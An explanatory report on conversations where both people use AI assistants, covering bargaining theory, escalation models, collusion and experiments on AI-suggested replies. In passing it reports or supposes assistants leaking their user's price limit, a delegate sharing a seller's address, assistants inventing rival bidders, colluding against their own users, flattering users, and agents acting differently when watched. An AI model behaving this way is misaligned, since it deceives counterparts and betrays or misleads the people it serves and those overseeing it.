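# Conversations in which each person is guided by their own AI assistant

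## What changes when both people have an assistant

AI systems now help people write to one another by suggesting replies, correcting drafts, advising on what to say and sometimes composing and sending the whole message. Often only one person in a conversation has this help. When both have it, each person reads text that the other's AI helped write, and their own AI uses that text as input. Researchers want to know how this affects whether the two reach a deal, how good the deal is, and what they think of each other afterwards. They also want to know whether two assisted people are more likely to escalate a dispute, manipulate each other or collude.

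In a simple example, a woman advertises a used bicycle online and would accept no less than 40 dollars. A man who answers the advertisement would pay up to 80. Each uses an assistant, an AI system that helps one person in a conversation with another, to draft their messages. The seller is her assistant's principal, the person it works for, and the buyer is her counterpart. The buyer is likewise his own assistant's principal, and the seller is his counterpart.

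### What the two have to gain

The seller's 40 and the buyer's 80 are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still rather deal than walk away. Rowe explains in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT course sheet, that a party stops where its best option without a deal becomes preferable to going on. The seller's 40 may be what a repair shop has offered her. The range of possible agreement runs from 40 to 80. If the buyer's limit were 30, there would be no such range, and no honest message could produce a sale that both should want.

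At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 40 dollars and the buyer gains 80 − *p*, so together they gain 40 dollars at any price. This is the joint gain, the total value an agreement creates compared with no agreement, and haggling over the price only divides it. The joint gain disappears if the two fail to agree and grows if they find something else to trade. Rowe gives the example of a house seller who does not care about the curtains, which the buyer would value greatly. The bicycle might come with a lock and a child seat that are together worth 5 dollars to the seller and 20 to the buyer. Adding them to the sale raises the joint gain from 40 to 55 dollars.

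Even a simple sale is hard because neither person knows the other's limit. The seller does better if the buyer believes she cannot go below 65, and the buyer does better if she believes he cannot go above 50. If both keep pretending for long enough, they lose a sale worth 40 dollars to them. An assistant adds another way for the seller's limit to leak, since she will probably have to tell it her limit for it to bargain well. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes tests in which several small OpenAI models playing the seller often revealed their limit early, against their instructions. Models have improved a great deal since, so the rate is out of date, but any assistant that has been given the limit could still reveal it.

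A quarrel between partners or colleagues has no reservation prices, and the two people have to live or work together afterwards. The bicycle example represents the measurable part of such conversations.

### Roles and arrangements

The research field is called AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), define it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them to achieve that person's goals. Their definition excludes conversations with a chatbot that represents nobody and the ranking of news feeds. They distinguish systems by how much the AI changes a message, the medium, the goal, how much the AI is supervised, and whether it serves the sender or the receiver. Most tools at the time served senders. A receiver's tool might warn the bicycle buyer that the phrase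 "barely ridden" does not fit the photographs.

The definition leaves out a common use, in which people ask an AI whether to apologise after an argument or stand their ground, and then write the message themselves. *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people who do this and treats it as a separate practice, AI-guided communication. The difference may be slight for the recipient, since the AI has shaped the message either way, so this report counts both practices as assistance.

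An assistant can take one of three roles, which Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared in an online trading game for groups of three:

- An **adviser** proposes and the person decides. The bicycle seller's assistant suggests "I could do 70" and gives a reason; she sends it, changes it or ignores it.
- A **coach** waits for the person's own draft and comments on it. The seller types "60, final offer", and the assistant points out that the buyer has not yet named a figure.
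- A **delegate** acts without asking each time. The seller finds out later what it offered. In the game that Zhu and colleagues ran, she could read its reasoning but could not veto the move.

The roles differ in how much of the AI's text reaches the other person, and in whether anyone can catch errors before it does. The delegate role has already caused problems in practice. *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) reports that an AI agent acting for a seller on Facebook Marketplace gave out his pickup address and arranged a deal, and that the buyer then turned up unexpectedly.

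An AI assistant can help the seller, the buyer, both or neither. Commerce already has examples of one-sided help. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) recounts that Walmart began using an automated negotiator in 2022 for supplier contracts that its staff could not have negotiated individually. Shoppers also use assistants to negotiate. In November 2026, a Chinese online store asked customers to stop repeatedly sending Qwen, Alibaba's assistant, to haggle with its staff, according to Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI*. One customer said that Qwen had complimented the seller and brought the price of a pan down from 210 yuan to 180.

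Assistance is two-sided when each person has a separate assistant, as in the bicycle sale. Two people can instead share one assistant, a neutral intermediary that owes them both the same duties. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested such an intermediary in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. It questioned each party in confidence after a deal and proposed a better one.

Two assistants can be hard to tell apart from a shared one. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the two people never write to each other. Each chats with an agent that stands in for the other person, and the two agents pass information between them. In one proposed design, for people who argue about politics, the agents leave out the outbursts and pass on only the arguments. A single designer has chosen the goal for both agents.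 Facebook Marketplace is a similar case. Meta (2026) announced that its AI would suggest prices to sellers and draft and send their replies about availability, while EcommerceBytes' *Facebook Marketplace Makes It Easier to Ask Sellers Questions* describes a button with which Meta AI proposes questions to the buyer, so one company helps both people in the same chat. The useful test is whom each assistant works for. If the buyer's assistant works only for him and doesn't reveal that he would pay 80 dollars, he has his own assistant, even when the seller's runs on the same model.

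### Three fears and an ambiguity

Escalation happens when each side answers the other with a more hostile or more demanding move. The seller's assistant opens at 95. The buyer's assistant interprets this as an insult and recommends answering with 25 and a remark about the rust. Neither person would have started there, and they lose a sale that was worth 40 dollars to them. A personal quarrel is likely to escalate differently. Each assistant gets only one person's account of the events, and if the assistants tend to agree with their users (researchers call this sycophancy), both people return to the conversation surer that they are right.

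Manipulation is influence that works through deception, pressure or exploited weakness rather than through reasons the person would endorse. Hancock and colleagues warn that no fixed line divides it from ordinary self-presentation, and that people may accept strategic messages in business that they would resent from a romantic partner. In an arms race, the seller's assistant makes up a rival bidder, and the buyer's assistant is ready with a made-up cheaper bicycle. These lies roughly cancel out, so neither person gains, but whoever stops first is at a disadvantage, and both now have to discount everything they read, including what is true. Unlike escalation, which can ruin one conversation between two honest people, an arms race can make messages less valuable to everyone even if every conversation stays polite. In the extreme case, Hancock and colleagues imagine a world in which people can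 trust hardly any exchange that isn't face to face.

Tacit collusion is coordination that arises without explicit agreement and harms someone outside it. Who counts as outside depends on who is coordinating, and the term covers two quite different worries.

In one of them, the assistants coordinate in ways that harm their own users. Suppose both have learned to close deals quickly. They settle on 60 dollars within two messages, and neither mentions the lock and the child seat, so the two people miss out on 15 dollars without knowing it. Or suppose one company made both assistants, and both recommend its paid escrow service for a sale that two neighbours could settle in cash. In both cases, each user sees only their own assistant, which seems to be doing its job.

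In the other, two assisted parties coordinate at an outsider's expense. Suppose two people in the same town are selling similar bicycles. Their assistants watch each other's listings, each learns that a price cut only provokes another, and both hold at 75. The sellers benefit, but buyers pay more. Evidence of this pattern is little help in judging whether assistants betray their own users, because here they are serving them. In either case, coordination alone is no sign of trouble. Two assistants that discover the trade in the lock and the child seat have also coordinated, and everyone is better off.

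### Why one-sided results do not add up

Doubling the measured effect of one assistant does not reliably give the effect of two, because each assistant responds to what the other has written. The buyer's assistant drafts a message, the seller's assistant drafts an answer, and the buyer's assistant bases its next draft on that answer. A slight bias toward warmth or suspicion in either assistant can grow with each round or die out, and a test with one assistant cannot show which will happen. People can pass on the bias too. Hancock and colleagues point out that conversation partners tend to adopt each other's wording, so AI text may change how the other person writes. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) found that one person's use of AI-suggested replies made the other person's unaided messages more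 positive.

Zhu and colleagues name three links that bargaining adds, which are absent when someone consults an AI about, say, a diagnosis. A player gains only through trades that somebody else accepts. Each completed trade changes what remains for the others to trade. Each offer also reveals something about the limits of the person who made it, which changes everyone else's best reply. This third link matters most for the bicycle. A seller whose assistant reads hesitations well has an advantage over a buyer who types for himself, but a smaller one over a buyer whose own assistant removes those hesitations.

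The value of an assistant depends on the other person's assistant. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a staff marketplace run entirely by AI delegates, items sold for an average of $24.18 when a stronger model sold to a weaker one, and $18.63 when the buyer also had a stronger model. The items in the two groups may have differed, so the gap is only a rough measure.

Expectations also change. In a one-sided experiment, the counterpart usually assumes that a courteous message comes from a courteous person. Once everyone has an assistant, courtesy takes no effort, and Hancock and colleagues raise the possibility that readers will no longer learn anything about the sender from such cues. A benefit that depends on the counterpart not suspecting an AI may disappear once assistants are widely used.

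### The ideal test

The cleanest way to find out what changes is to decide randomly and independently whether each person gets an assistant. This creates four groups of pairs, in which neither person has an assistant, only the seller does, only the buyer does, or both do. The invented figures below give the share of pairs in each group that agree on a sale.

| | Buyer without assistant | Buyer with assistant |
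|---|---|---|
| **Seller without assistant** | 90% | 85% |
| **Seller with assistant** | 85% | 60% |

When only one person has an assistant, the share of pairs that complete a sale falls by 5 percentage points, from 90% to 85%. Adding the two effects predicts 80% when both people have one, but the true figure is 60%. The interaction is therefore 60 − 85 − 85 + 90 = −20 percentage points. No study of one-sided assistance could find it, because such a study never observes pairs in which both people have an assistant. If each sale produces a joint gain of 40 dollars, the average gain per pair falls from 36 dollars with no assistants to 24 dollars with two. The average price of completed sales might be 60 dollars in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at prices would see no effect.

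Independent assignment helps researchers isolate the effect of each person's assistant. If people choose whether to use an assistant, keen hagglers may choose it more often, and researchers could mistake the effect of their keenness for an effect of the AI. If whole groups receive access together, researchers can measure the effect of general access but can't tell whose assistant caused it. Zhu and colleagues assigned access in this way. Between 28 and 38 percent of their participants, depending on the role on offer, never used the AI to make a proposal, so their assisted groups included both people who used it for proposals and people who didn't. A full test would also vary whether people know about the other side's assistant, and would follow each pair for longer than one conversation.

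Hohenstein and colleagues used the four-cell design to study short suggested replies, a modest form of help. Most of the evidence on assistants that draft whole arguments or bargain is less direct. Formal models predict what both sides would do if they followed good advice perfectly, which real people don't. Experiments on people using assistants are the closest evidence, but they tend to be brief and to pair strangers with little at stake. Studies of advice to one side of a quarrel record what an assistant tells an aggrieved person and what that person then intends to do, but they don't include the other person's response.

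Other research removes people from the conversation. In the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations*, entrants wrote and refined instructions for AI agents, which then did the negotiating. Such trials, like simulations of persuasion between agents, let two AI systems react to each other, but they leave out human edits, such as a seller deleting a rude sentence before sending a message. Market data can reveal collusion against outsiders over long periods and with real money, but mostly among firms that set prices and do not converse. Experiments in which both people share one assistant indicate how much joint gain they miss when each confides only in their own.

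## What theory predicts when both sides are advised

Economists and mathematicians worked out most of the relevant theory decades before AI assistants existed. Their bargaining models assume that each person finds the best reply to what the other is doing, but people do this only roughly. Someone with a capable assistant may come closer, so the old results may fit assisted people better than unassisted ones. The payoffs and coefficients below are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of what real assistants do.

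### The choice to use an assistant

Suppose a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 50 when neither has an assistant. If only one has an assistant, that person gets 65 and the other gets 30. If both have one, each gets 45. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Buyer without assistant | Buyer with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller without assistant** | 50, 50 | 30, 65 |
| **Seller with assistant** | 65, 30 | 45, 45 |

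The seller does better with an assistant whether or not the buyer has one. Using one raises her payoff from 50 to 65 if he has none, and from 30 to 45 if he has one. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. The buyer reasons in the same way, so both use assistants and each gets 45, which is 5 less than if neither had one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off without assistants, but whoever gave theirs up alone would drop from 45 to 30.

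If the last payoff is 60 each instead of 45 each, using an assistant is still dominant (65 beats 50, and 60 beats 30), but both people end up 10 better off than without assistants, so there is no longer a dilemma. The other three cells are the same in both versions, so researchers who studied only one-sided assistance could not tell the two versions apart.

The pair's total falls from 100 to 90 in the first version and rises to 120 in the second. A fall is plausible if assistants mostly fight over shares and cause some deals to fail. A rise is plausible if they find trades that the two people would have missed, like the bicycle lock and the child seat. The assistant's role may also matter. In Zhu and colleagues' trading game, as Yang and Nyarko summarise it, people preferred an adviser but did better with a delegate.

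In the game, both people choose once, at the same time, and cannot make a binding agreement. Two colleagues who write to each other every day might agree not to use assistants, though neither could easily check whether the other had kept to it.

### Bargaining with hidden limits

The adoption game takes its payoffs as given, so explaining where a loss might come from requires a model of the bargaining. The standard model is the sealed-offer game analysed in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983). The buyer and the seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade, here at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise they don't trade.

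Suppose each person knows their own reservation price but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars. In the best-known equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which each is the best reply to the other), the seller asks for two thirds of her limit plus 25 dollars, and the buyer offers two thirds of his limit plus 8.33. The bicycle seller, whose limit is 40, asks for 51.67. The buyer, whose limit is 80, offers 61.67, and they trade at 56.67.

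She asks for 51.67 rather than 40 because at 51.67 the expected gain from asking for one more dollar equals the expected loss. The buyer's offer will exceed 51.67 with probability 35%, and in those cases the extra dollar on her price brings her 50 cents, for an expected gain of 17.5 cents. The extra dollar also adds a 1.5% risk of losing a sale on which she would have made 11.67, for an expected loss of 17.5 cents.

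If the buyer's limit were 60, he would offer 48.33 and the sale would fail, although the bicycle is worth 20 dollars more to him than to her. In this equilibrium, people trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25 dollars, a quarter of the range. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected gain is 9/64, which is 84% of the 1/6 they would gain if every worthwhile sale went through. The loss is only 16%, even though 44% of worthwhile sales fail, because those sales would have produced the smallest gains.

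Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile sale when each side's limit is private, the possible limits overlap, either side may walk away, and no outsider pays a subsidy. If both limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, securing every worthwhile sale would take a subsidy of at least 1/6 per pair, as much as the whole expected gain from those sales. They also showed that without a subsidy, no procedure can achieve an expected gain above 9/64.

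Their proof covers conversations between assistants because any equilibrium of any bargaining game can be reproduced by a trusted coordinator. The coordinator hears both limits in confidence, works out what each person would have done, and carries out the result. If the seller had a reason to lie to the coordinator, she would already have had a reason to bargain differently in the original game. Two AI delegates that exchange hundreds of messages overnight are also playing a bargaining game, so however well they write, they can't get past 84% unless they change one of the assumptions.

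Real people may also fall short of the limit or beat it, because they don't reply perfectly. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) works out what happens when bargainers reason only one or two steps ahead. One-step bargainers treat the other person's price as random, which makes them too optimistic. The bicycle seller would then ask for 60 dollars and the buyer would offer 53.33, so a sale worth 40 dollars would fail. Two-step bargainers expect the other person to overreach, so they ask for slightly less than the equilibrium price. The last column below follows from Crawford's trading rules.

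| How both people bargain | Difference in limits needed for a sale | Share of all pairs that trade | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State their true limits | $0 | 50% | 100% |
| Reason two steps ahead | about $17 | 35% | over 90% |
| Reply perfectly | $25 | 28% | 84% |
| Reason one step ahead | $50 | 12.5% | 50% |

The effect of good advice depends on how people bargain without it. If two overconfident hagglers each got an assistant that replies perfectly, they would go from half the possible gain to 84%. The same advice would leave two fairly candid people worse off, even though each assistant gives its own user the best answer available. Experienced bargainers might notice little difference, since *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports that offers over 50 rounds agreed well with the equilibrium. The worrying outcome is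 better bluffing. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that training a small model for profit made it a stronger but less honest bargainer, and that training both sides together lowered the total gain.

Assistants could do more good by making it safe to disclose information. A promise of confidentiality isn't enough, because a seller who expects her assistant to share what she says can mislead it. Evidence works better. Suppose every seller has a written offer from a repair shop, and buyers know this. A seller with an offer of 60 shows it, since it supports a high price. Buyers then assume that a seller who shows nothing has 50 at most, so the seller with 50 shows hers, and the same reasoning applies down to the lowest offer. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces this argument to Grossman and Milgrom and notes that it can fail when sender and receiver rank the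 information differently. An assistant that could confirm the figure in the shop's email without revealing the rest would make such proof easy. More sales would go through, but a seller with a poor offer would get a lower price, because buyers would infer the poor offer even if she didn't show it.

Timing can also make disclosure safe. Yang and Nyarko point out that both sides benefit from openness, but only the person who opens up risks exploitation. Once the price is fixed, that risk mostly disappears. They cite a procurement experiment in which 94% of winning suppliers recommended the location the buyer valued most, compared with 42% of bidders before the auction. The bicycle seller could likewise agree on 60 dollars first and then admit that she has no use for the child seat.

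Two of the assumptions may be false in a given case. If everyone knows that the seller's limit is below 50 and the buyer's is above it, they can trade at 50 and lose nothing, and an assistant that knows the local market might be able to establish this. The proof also assumes that people are indifferent to risk. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient trade becomes possible if people dislike risk enough.

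### What words can convey

People who bargain or quarrel exchange reasons as well as prices, and most of those reasons are easy to state and hard to check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when the two people want slightly different things, the speaker can credibly report only which range the truth lies in.

Suppose a woman asks a colleague to help with a job. She knows how many hours of his time it needs, but he knows only that the number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. He wants to give exactly what the job needs, and she would like him to give one hour more. For each of them, the loss from missing their preferred number is the square of the miss. If he believed her figures, she would add an hour to each, he would learn to subtract it, and she would add more, so he can't rely on any exact figure she gives. But she can say "small"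 when the job needs less than 3 hours and "big" when it needs more. He then gives the average for that group, which is 1.5 hours for "small" and 6.5 for "big". If the job needs exactly 3 hours, she would like 4, which is 2.5 away from either answer, so she doesn't care which word she uses. She prefers to say "small" for any shorter job and "big" for any longer one, so he can believe either word.

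When their wishes differ by one hour, her messages can credibly distinguish at most two grades. If she wanted only 12 extra minutes, they could distinguish up to five. At 2.5 extra hours or more, her messages carry no information. The number of grades depends on how far apart their wishes are, not on how well she writes, so an assistant that only improves her prose cannot add another.

Claims about price limits are an extreme case. Every seller wants a higher price, so a seller with a limit of 40 has as much reason to say "I can't go below 65" as one with a limit of 64. Sobel shows that when every sender would like the same response, claims with no direct effect on payoffs cannot change what the receiver does. Comparisons are sometimes more credible. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender can credibly rank two things but cannot credibly say how much either is worth.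 A buyer who says he wants the child seat more than the lock weakens any claim that he badly wants the lock, and an assistant could encourage such comparisons.

Many messages are informative because they take effort. A careful apology impresses people partly because somebody who isn't sorry would rarely bother to write it. Economists call this costly signalling, and it works only while the signal is harder for insincere people to send than for sincere ones. Suppose that forgiveness is worth 4 to anyone who has hurt a friend, and that the effort of writing a thoughtful letter is 2 for a sorry person and 6 for an unrepentant one. Only the sorry person writes, and the friend can safely forgive whoever does. If an assistant reduces the effort to 1 for both, they both have a reason to write, and the friend can no longer tell from a letter who is sorry.

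The outcome depends on what the friend believed before reading the letter. Suppose she forgives when she thinks the writer is probably sorry. If she believes 7 in 10 offenders are sorry, she forgives everyone who writes. Sorry and unrepentant writers then both net 3, up from 2 and 0 respectively. If she believes only 4 in 10 are sorry, a letter is no longer enough for her to forgive, and the sorry person's net benefit drops from 2 to 0. Making polished letters easier to write can therefore save sincere people some work or take away their only way to show they are sorry. Sobel makes the related point that in the usual signalling models nearly everyone wastes effort to avoid being mistaken for someone worse.

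*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) found that when senders lose almost nothing by misreporting, the result comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. Communication could become worse still if readers skim every message because an AI probably wrote it. Writers would then have no reason to include anything true or specific, which would justify the skimming. Sobel calls this a babbling equilibrium and notes that it can occur even between two people who want exactly the same thing. People can escape it by using signals that assistants have not made easier to produce, such as a visit or a receipt.

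### A representative who cannot concede

A buyer gains nothing by saying that he can't pay more than 45 dollars if every buyer says so. Schelling's (1956) remedy, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, was to make the claim true. In his example, a man would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house but wants it for 16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000. Paying 17,000 would now cost him 22,000 in all, and the seller can see that, so she has to accept 16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling argued more generally that the power to constrain an opponent in bargaining may depend on the power to bind oneself. Dutta (2023) describes this idea as a third approach to bargaining, alongside models of alternating offers and models of reputation.

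A representative can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling's condition is that the instructions must be difficult or impossible to change and the other side must be able to see this. In the bicycle sale, two flexible people might split the joint gain of 40 dollars evenly and get 20 each. If only the buyer sends a delegate that cannot pay more than 45, the seller can gain 5 dollars or nothing, so she takes the 5 and he gains 35. If only the seller sends one that cannot go below 75, the amounts are reversed. If both send such delegates, no price is acceptable to both, and each person gets nothing.

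No choice is dominant here, unlike in the adoption game. A person does better by being bound if the other is flexible (35 dollars instead of 20) and by staying flexible if the other is bound (5 instead of 0), so whoever visibly commits first gets the larger share. Schelling considers two people bargaining by letter, where a stalemate is possible because each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. In the numerical example, if neither can see what the other has done, there is an equilibrium in which each binds themselves three times out of four. Both choices then bring 8.75 dollars on average. The two fail to agree in 56% of cases and together get an average of 17.50 of the 40 dollars available.

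Most delegates on a phone or laptop would fail Schelling's test because the counterpart cannot read their instructions and the owner can change them in seconds. When such a delegate writes that it has no authority to go below 75, the claim is cheap talk, though delegates may still try it. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a version of Schelling's tactic when an agent presents a user's soft preference as a hard limit. They found that AI agents bargained more aggressively when a simulated user took part.

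The company behind an assistant could make the commitment real. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a driver can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. A firm whose assistant handles millions of sales is in a similar position. If the assistant never went below a limit it had announced, buyers would learn this, and any seller who used it would benefit from its reputation. But buyers could benefit in the same way, and then more negotiations would end with two final offers and no sale. People who deal with each other repeatedly, like partners or colleagues, have their own reason to stand firm, because giving way today may suggest that they'll give way next time.

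Schelling also describes how to end a deadlock. People who have committed themselves to a position need an excuse to move, and the other side can provide one by showing that a concession is consistent with what they said before. If the seller has declared that she never drops her price, the buyer might suggest that she keep the price and include the lock. An assistant with no pride at stake may be good at finding such excuses, in quarrels as well as in sales. Assistants could therefore cause deadlocks or resolve them, depending on whether their users ask them to stand firm or to find a way out.

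### When each reply provokes a stronger one

People in a quarrel often just react. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist who studied the causes of war, described arms races between countries with two equations that leave strategy out altogether. If *x* is one side's hostility and *y* the other's, the equations are

rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

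The reaction terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side responds to the other's hostility. The restraint terms *a* and *b* measure how quickly each side calms down or tires. The constants *g* and *h* are standing grievances. The process settles at a finite level only if *ab* is greater than *kl*.

Suppose restraint and grievance are 1 on each side, and both people start from zero hostility. If both reactions are 0.8, hostility levels off at 5 for each person. If one person has an assistant that sharpens their replies and raises their reaction to 1.1, the product of the two reactions is 0.88. That is still below 1, so hostility still levels off, but at 17.5 for the assisted person and 15 for the other, whose hostility has tripled even though they have no assistant. If both have such an assistant, the product is 1.21 and hostility grows without limit.

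A short trial might miss the difference even if it tested two-sided assistance. After 3 units of time, which we can think of as roughly three exchanges, hostility is 3.5 on each side in the runaway case, and 2.9 and 2.6 in the bounded one. After 30 units, it is about 191 on each side in the runaway case and below 15 in the bounded one.

The equations distinguish three ways an assistant might affect an angry user. An assistant that convinces its user they have been wronged raises *g* or *h*. In the original quarrel with reactions of 0.8, doubling both grievances doubles the final level from 5 to 10, but the quarrel still levels off. An assistant that recommends a harsher reply to every slight raises *k* or *l*, which can make the quarrel escalate without limit. An assistant that suggests waiting until tomorrow raises *a* or *b*, which helps even if the assistant never says who is right.

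Strong reactions can also work in people's favour. If both reactions are 1.1 but the constants are −1, representing goodwill instead of grievance, hostility below 10 shrinks and gives way to growing friendliness, while hostility above 10 keeps growing. Two assistants that amplify whatever they receive could then quickly settle a minor quarrel but worsen a serious one. Among other things, the model ignores that people get bored, leave, or notice what is happening and apologise. It also treats the coefficients as fixed, although an assistant could change its advice when a quarrel escalates.

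### When it pays to hold back together

Two sellers can collude without a word if each expects to lose more later than they would gain by undercutting now. Suppose that two dealers sell similar bicycles every week. If both hold the price at 75 dollars, each makes 30 a week. A dealer who undercuts the other makes 50 in that week, but the other then cuts too, and both make 10 a week from then on. Let *d* be the weight of next week relative to this one, which combines patience with the chance that there will be a next week. Holding the price is worth 30/(1 − *d*) in total, and undercutting is worth 50 + 10*d*/(1 − *d*). The dealers can sustain the high price if

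*d* ≥ (50 − 30) / (50 − 10) = 0.5

In general, collusion requires *d* to be at least the one-off gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheating payoff and the payoff after punishment. At *d* = 0.9, holding is worth 300 and undercutting 140, so both hold. At *d* = 0.2, holding is worth 37.50 and undercutting 52.50, so both cut. The condition also assumes that each dealer notices when the other cheats. Even when it is met, collusion is possible but not guaranteed, because competing every week is also an equilibrium. Shops that reprice the same goods every day come closest to meeting the condition, and researchers have looked there for pricing data.

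The sale of a used bicycle rarely meets this condition. The buyer and seller will probably never deal again, so *d* is close to zero. If both know which message will be the last, neither has a reason to hold back in that message, or therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. There is also usually no outsider to exploit, because a price that is better for one is worse for the other. Two purchasing managers who negotiate every month, or two landlords on the same street, are more likely to meet the condition, and assistants that watch prices for them would make cheating easier to notice.

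The assistants may meet again even when their users don't, since the same two products could face each other in thousands of sales a day. They can learn to bargain less hard against each other at their users' expense only if something carries over from one conversation to the next and somebody profits from it. An assistant that keeps no memory of past conversations and has no stake in the next one has a *d* of zero. But if one company supplies both assistants, trains them on completed sales and rewards speed, both may hurry their users into poor deals without any threat of punishment, because the same company shapes both sides.

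## Experiments on messaging between assisted people

Two assistants could help or harm a pair, depending on how people use the suggestions and react to each other's messages. Hohenstein and colleagues came closest to measuring this in everyday chat. They recruited 438 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in 219 pairs. Each pair discussed by text what the marketplace should do about clients who unfairly reject finished work, and had to agree on the three best changes. Google's smart-reply system offered some participants short answers that they could tap instead of typing. The researchers randomly assigned each person separately to see these suggestions or not, so both people in a pair might have them, or one, or neither. The average chat lasted just under seven minutes and contained 21 messages.

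### Actual and suspected use

People who had smart replies didn't have to use them, so comparing heavy users with light users would mix up the effect of the suggestions with the effect of personality. The researchers therefore used the random draw as what statisticians call an instrument. The draw is unrelated to personality, so if partners rate people with access to smart replies more highly, the access must be the reason. Dividing the difference in ratings by the difference in use between people with and without access gives the effect of use. For example, if access raises the share of smart replies in someone's messages from 0 to 20% and raises their partner's rating of them by 0.4 points, each extra 10 percentage points of smart replies raises the rating by 0.2 points. The method works only if access affects the partner solely through the smart replies they receive. That is plausible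 here, because nobody knew whether the other person had suggestions or which of their messages were suggested.

Smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages people sent. The more smart replies a partner used, the more cooperative and friendly that partner seemed, though not more or less dominant. Both effects are statistically significant but imprecise (the estimate for cooperation is 2.4 times its standard error). Access to smart replies also increased messages sent per minute by about 10%.

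After the chat, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked people how often they thought their partner had used them. The guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (r = 0.22), which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the guesses. People who suspected more use rated their partner as less cooperative, less friendly and more dominant, even after the researchers adjusted for actual use. Someone who benefited from using smart replies could therefore still be rated worse if their partner suspected it.

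The gain is a causal estimate, but the loss is only a correlation, since nobody assigned the suspicions at random. Someone who had a disappointing chat may have blamed a machine, in which case the partner's coldness caused the suspicion.

The experiment had all four combinations of assisted and unassisted people, but the published analysis doesn't report how the effect of one person's assistant depends on whether the other person has one. It estimates the effect of the partner's smart replies while holding the reader's own access constant. The researchers also dropped six pairs in which more than three quarters of the messages were smart replies, because these people had mostly clicked and hadn't really talked. This makes sense in a study of conversation, but it removed the pairs that came closest to two assistants talking to each other.

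### How tone spreads

Smart replies made the partner's own typed messages only slightly more positive. At the average rate of use, the estimated increase was about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

In a second experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues assigned 291 new pairs to receive positive suggestions such as "I like it", negative ones such as "No you are not", Google's standard ones, or none. Both people in a pair got the same kind. The app picked the positive and negative phrases at random from a list, regardless of what the two people were talking about. Chats with negative suggestions were more negative than chats with positive or standard ones, by about a third of a standard deviation. The standard suggestions had about the same effect as the positive ones, but chats with standard suggestions were not significantly more positive than chats with none.

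When the researchers removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the differences disappeared. The negative suggestions had made the conversation more negative because people sent them. People who saw or received them did not start typing unpleasant things themselves. In Richardson's arms-race equations, this corresponds to adding some hostility without making anyone react more strongly to it. That is mildly reassuring about escalation, but people in these groups knew that an AI was proposing replies and may have forgiven rude ones because of it. The result also fits poorly with the first experiment, where a partner's smart replies did affect what people typed.

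Both experiments predate current models. Google's system offered a few words at a time, whereas an assistant today can read the whole conversation and write a full reply. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) tested something closer to today's assistants, using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The study had 711 participants across 80 sessions. In each session, about nine people discussed a divisive political topic in chat rooms of three or four. They talked for four three-minute rounds and could change rooms after each one.

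Nobody had help in some sessions, while in others everyone received a new suggested message whenever somebody in the room posted. One version of the assistant had instructions to reinforce the user's stance, even if it was divisive, and a conciliatory version had instructions to acknowledge other people's points and look for common ground. People relied on these assistants far more than Hohenstein's participants relied on smart replies. The AI wrote 45% of messages in the stance-reinforcing sessions and 37% in the conciliatory ones, and people sent 96% of the suggestions they used without editing them.

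Huq and colleagues measured segregation by how closely the opinions of people in the same room matched, again on a scale from −1 to 1. With the conciliatory assistant, segregation fell by 0.135 over the session, while without help it stayed level or rose slightly. The stance-reinforcing assistant did not significantly change segregation, but the rooms' opinions diverged nearly three times as fast as without help. Only about 6% of people ever changed their stance, so the rooms changed mainly because people moved between them.

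The conciliatory suggestions made messages more positive by 0.136 on average, and made the messages that people typed themselves more positive by 0.047. The second increase is better evidence that tone spreads than the smart-reply experiments, though people with suggestions typed fewer messages and may have chosen different moments to type them. The stance-reinforcing assistant didn't make conversations hostile, and messages in those sessions were slightly more positive than in sessions without help. Anyone who disliked a discussion could go to another room instead of fighting.

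A follow-up replaced the suggestions with an on-screen reminder to acknowledge others' points and be cooperative. The 154 people who saw it wrote slightly more positive messages, but the reminder had no effect on who talked to whom. It seems to matter that the assistant does the writing.

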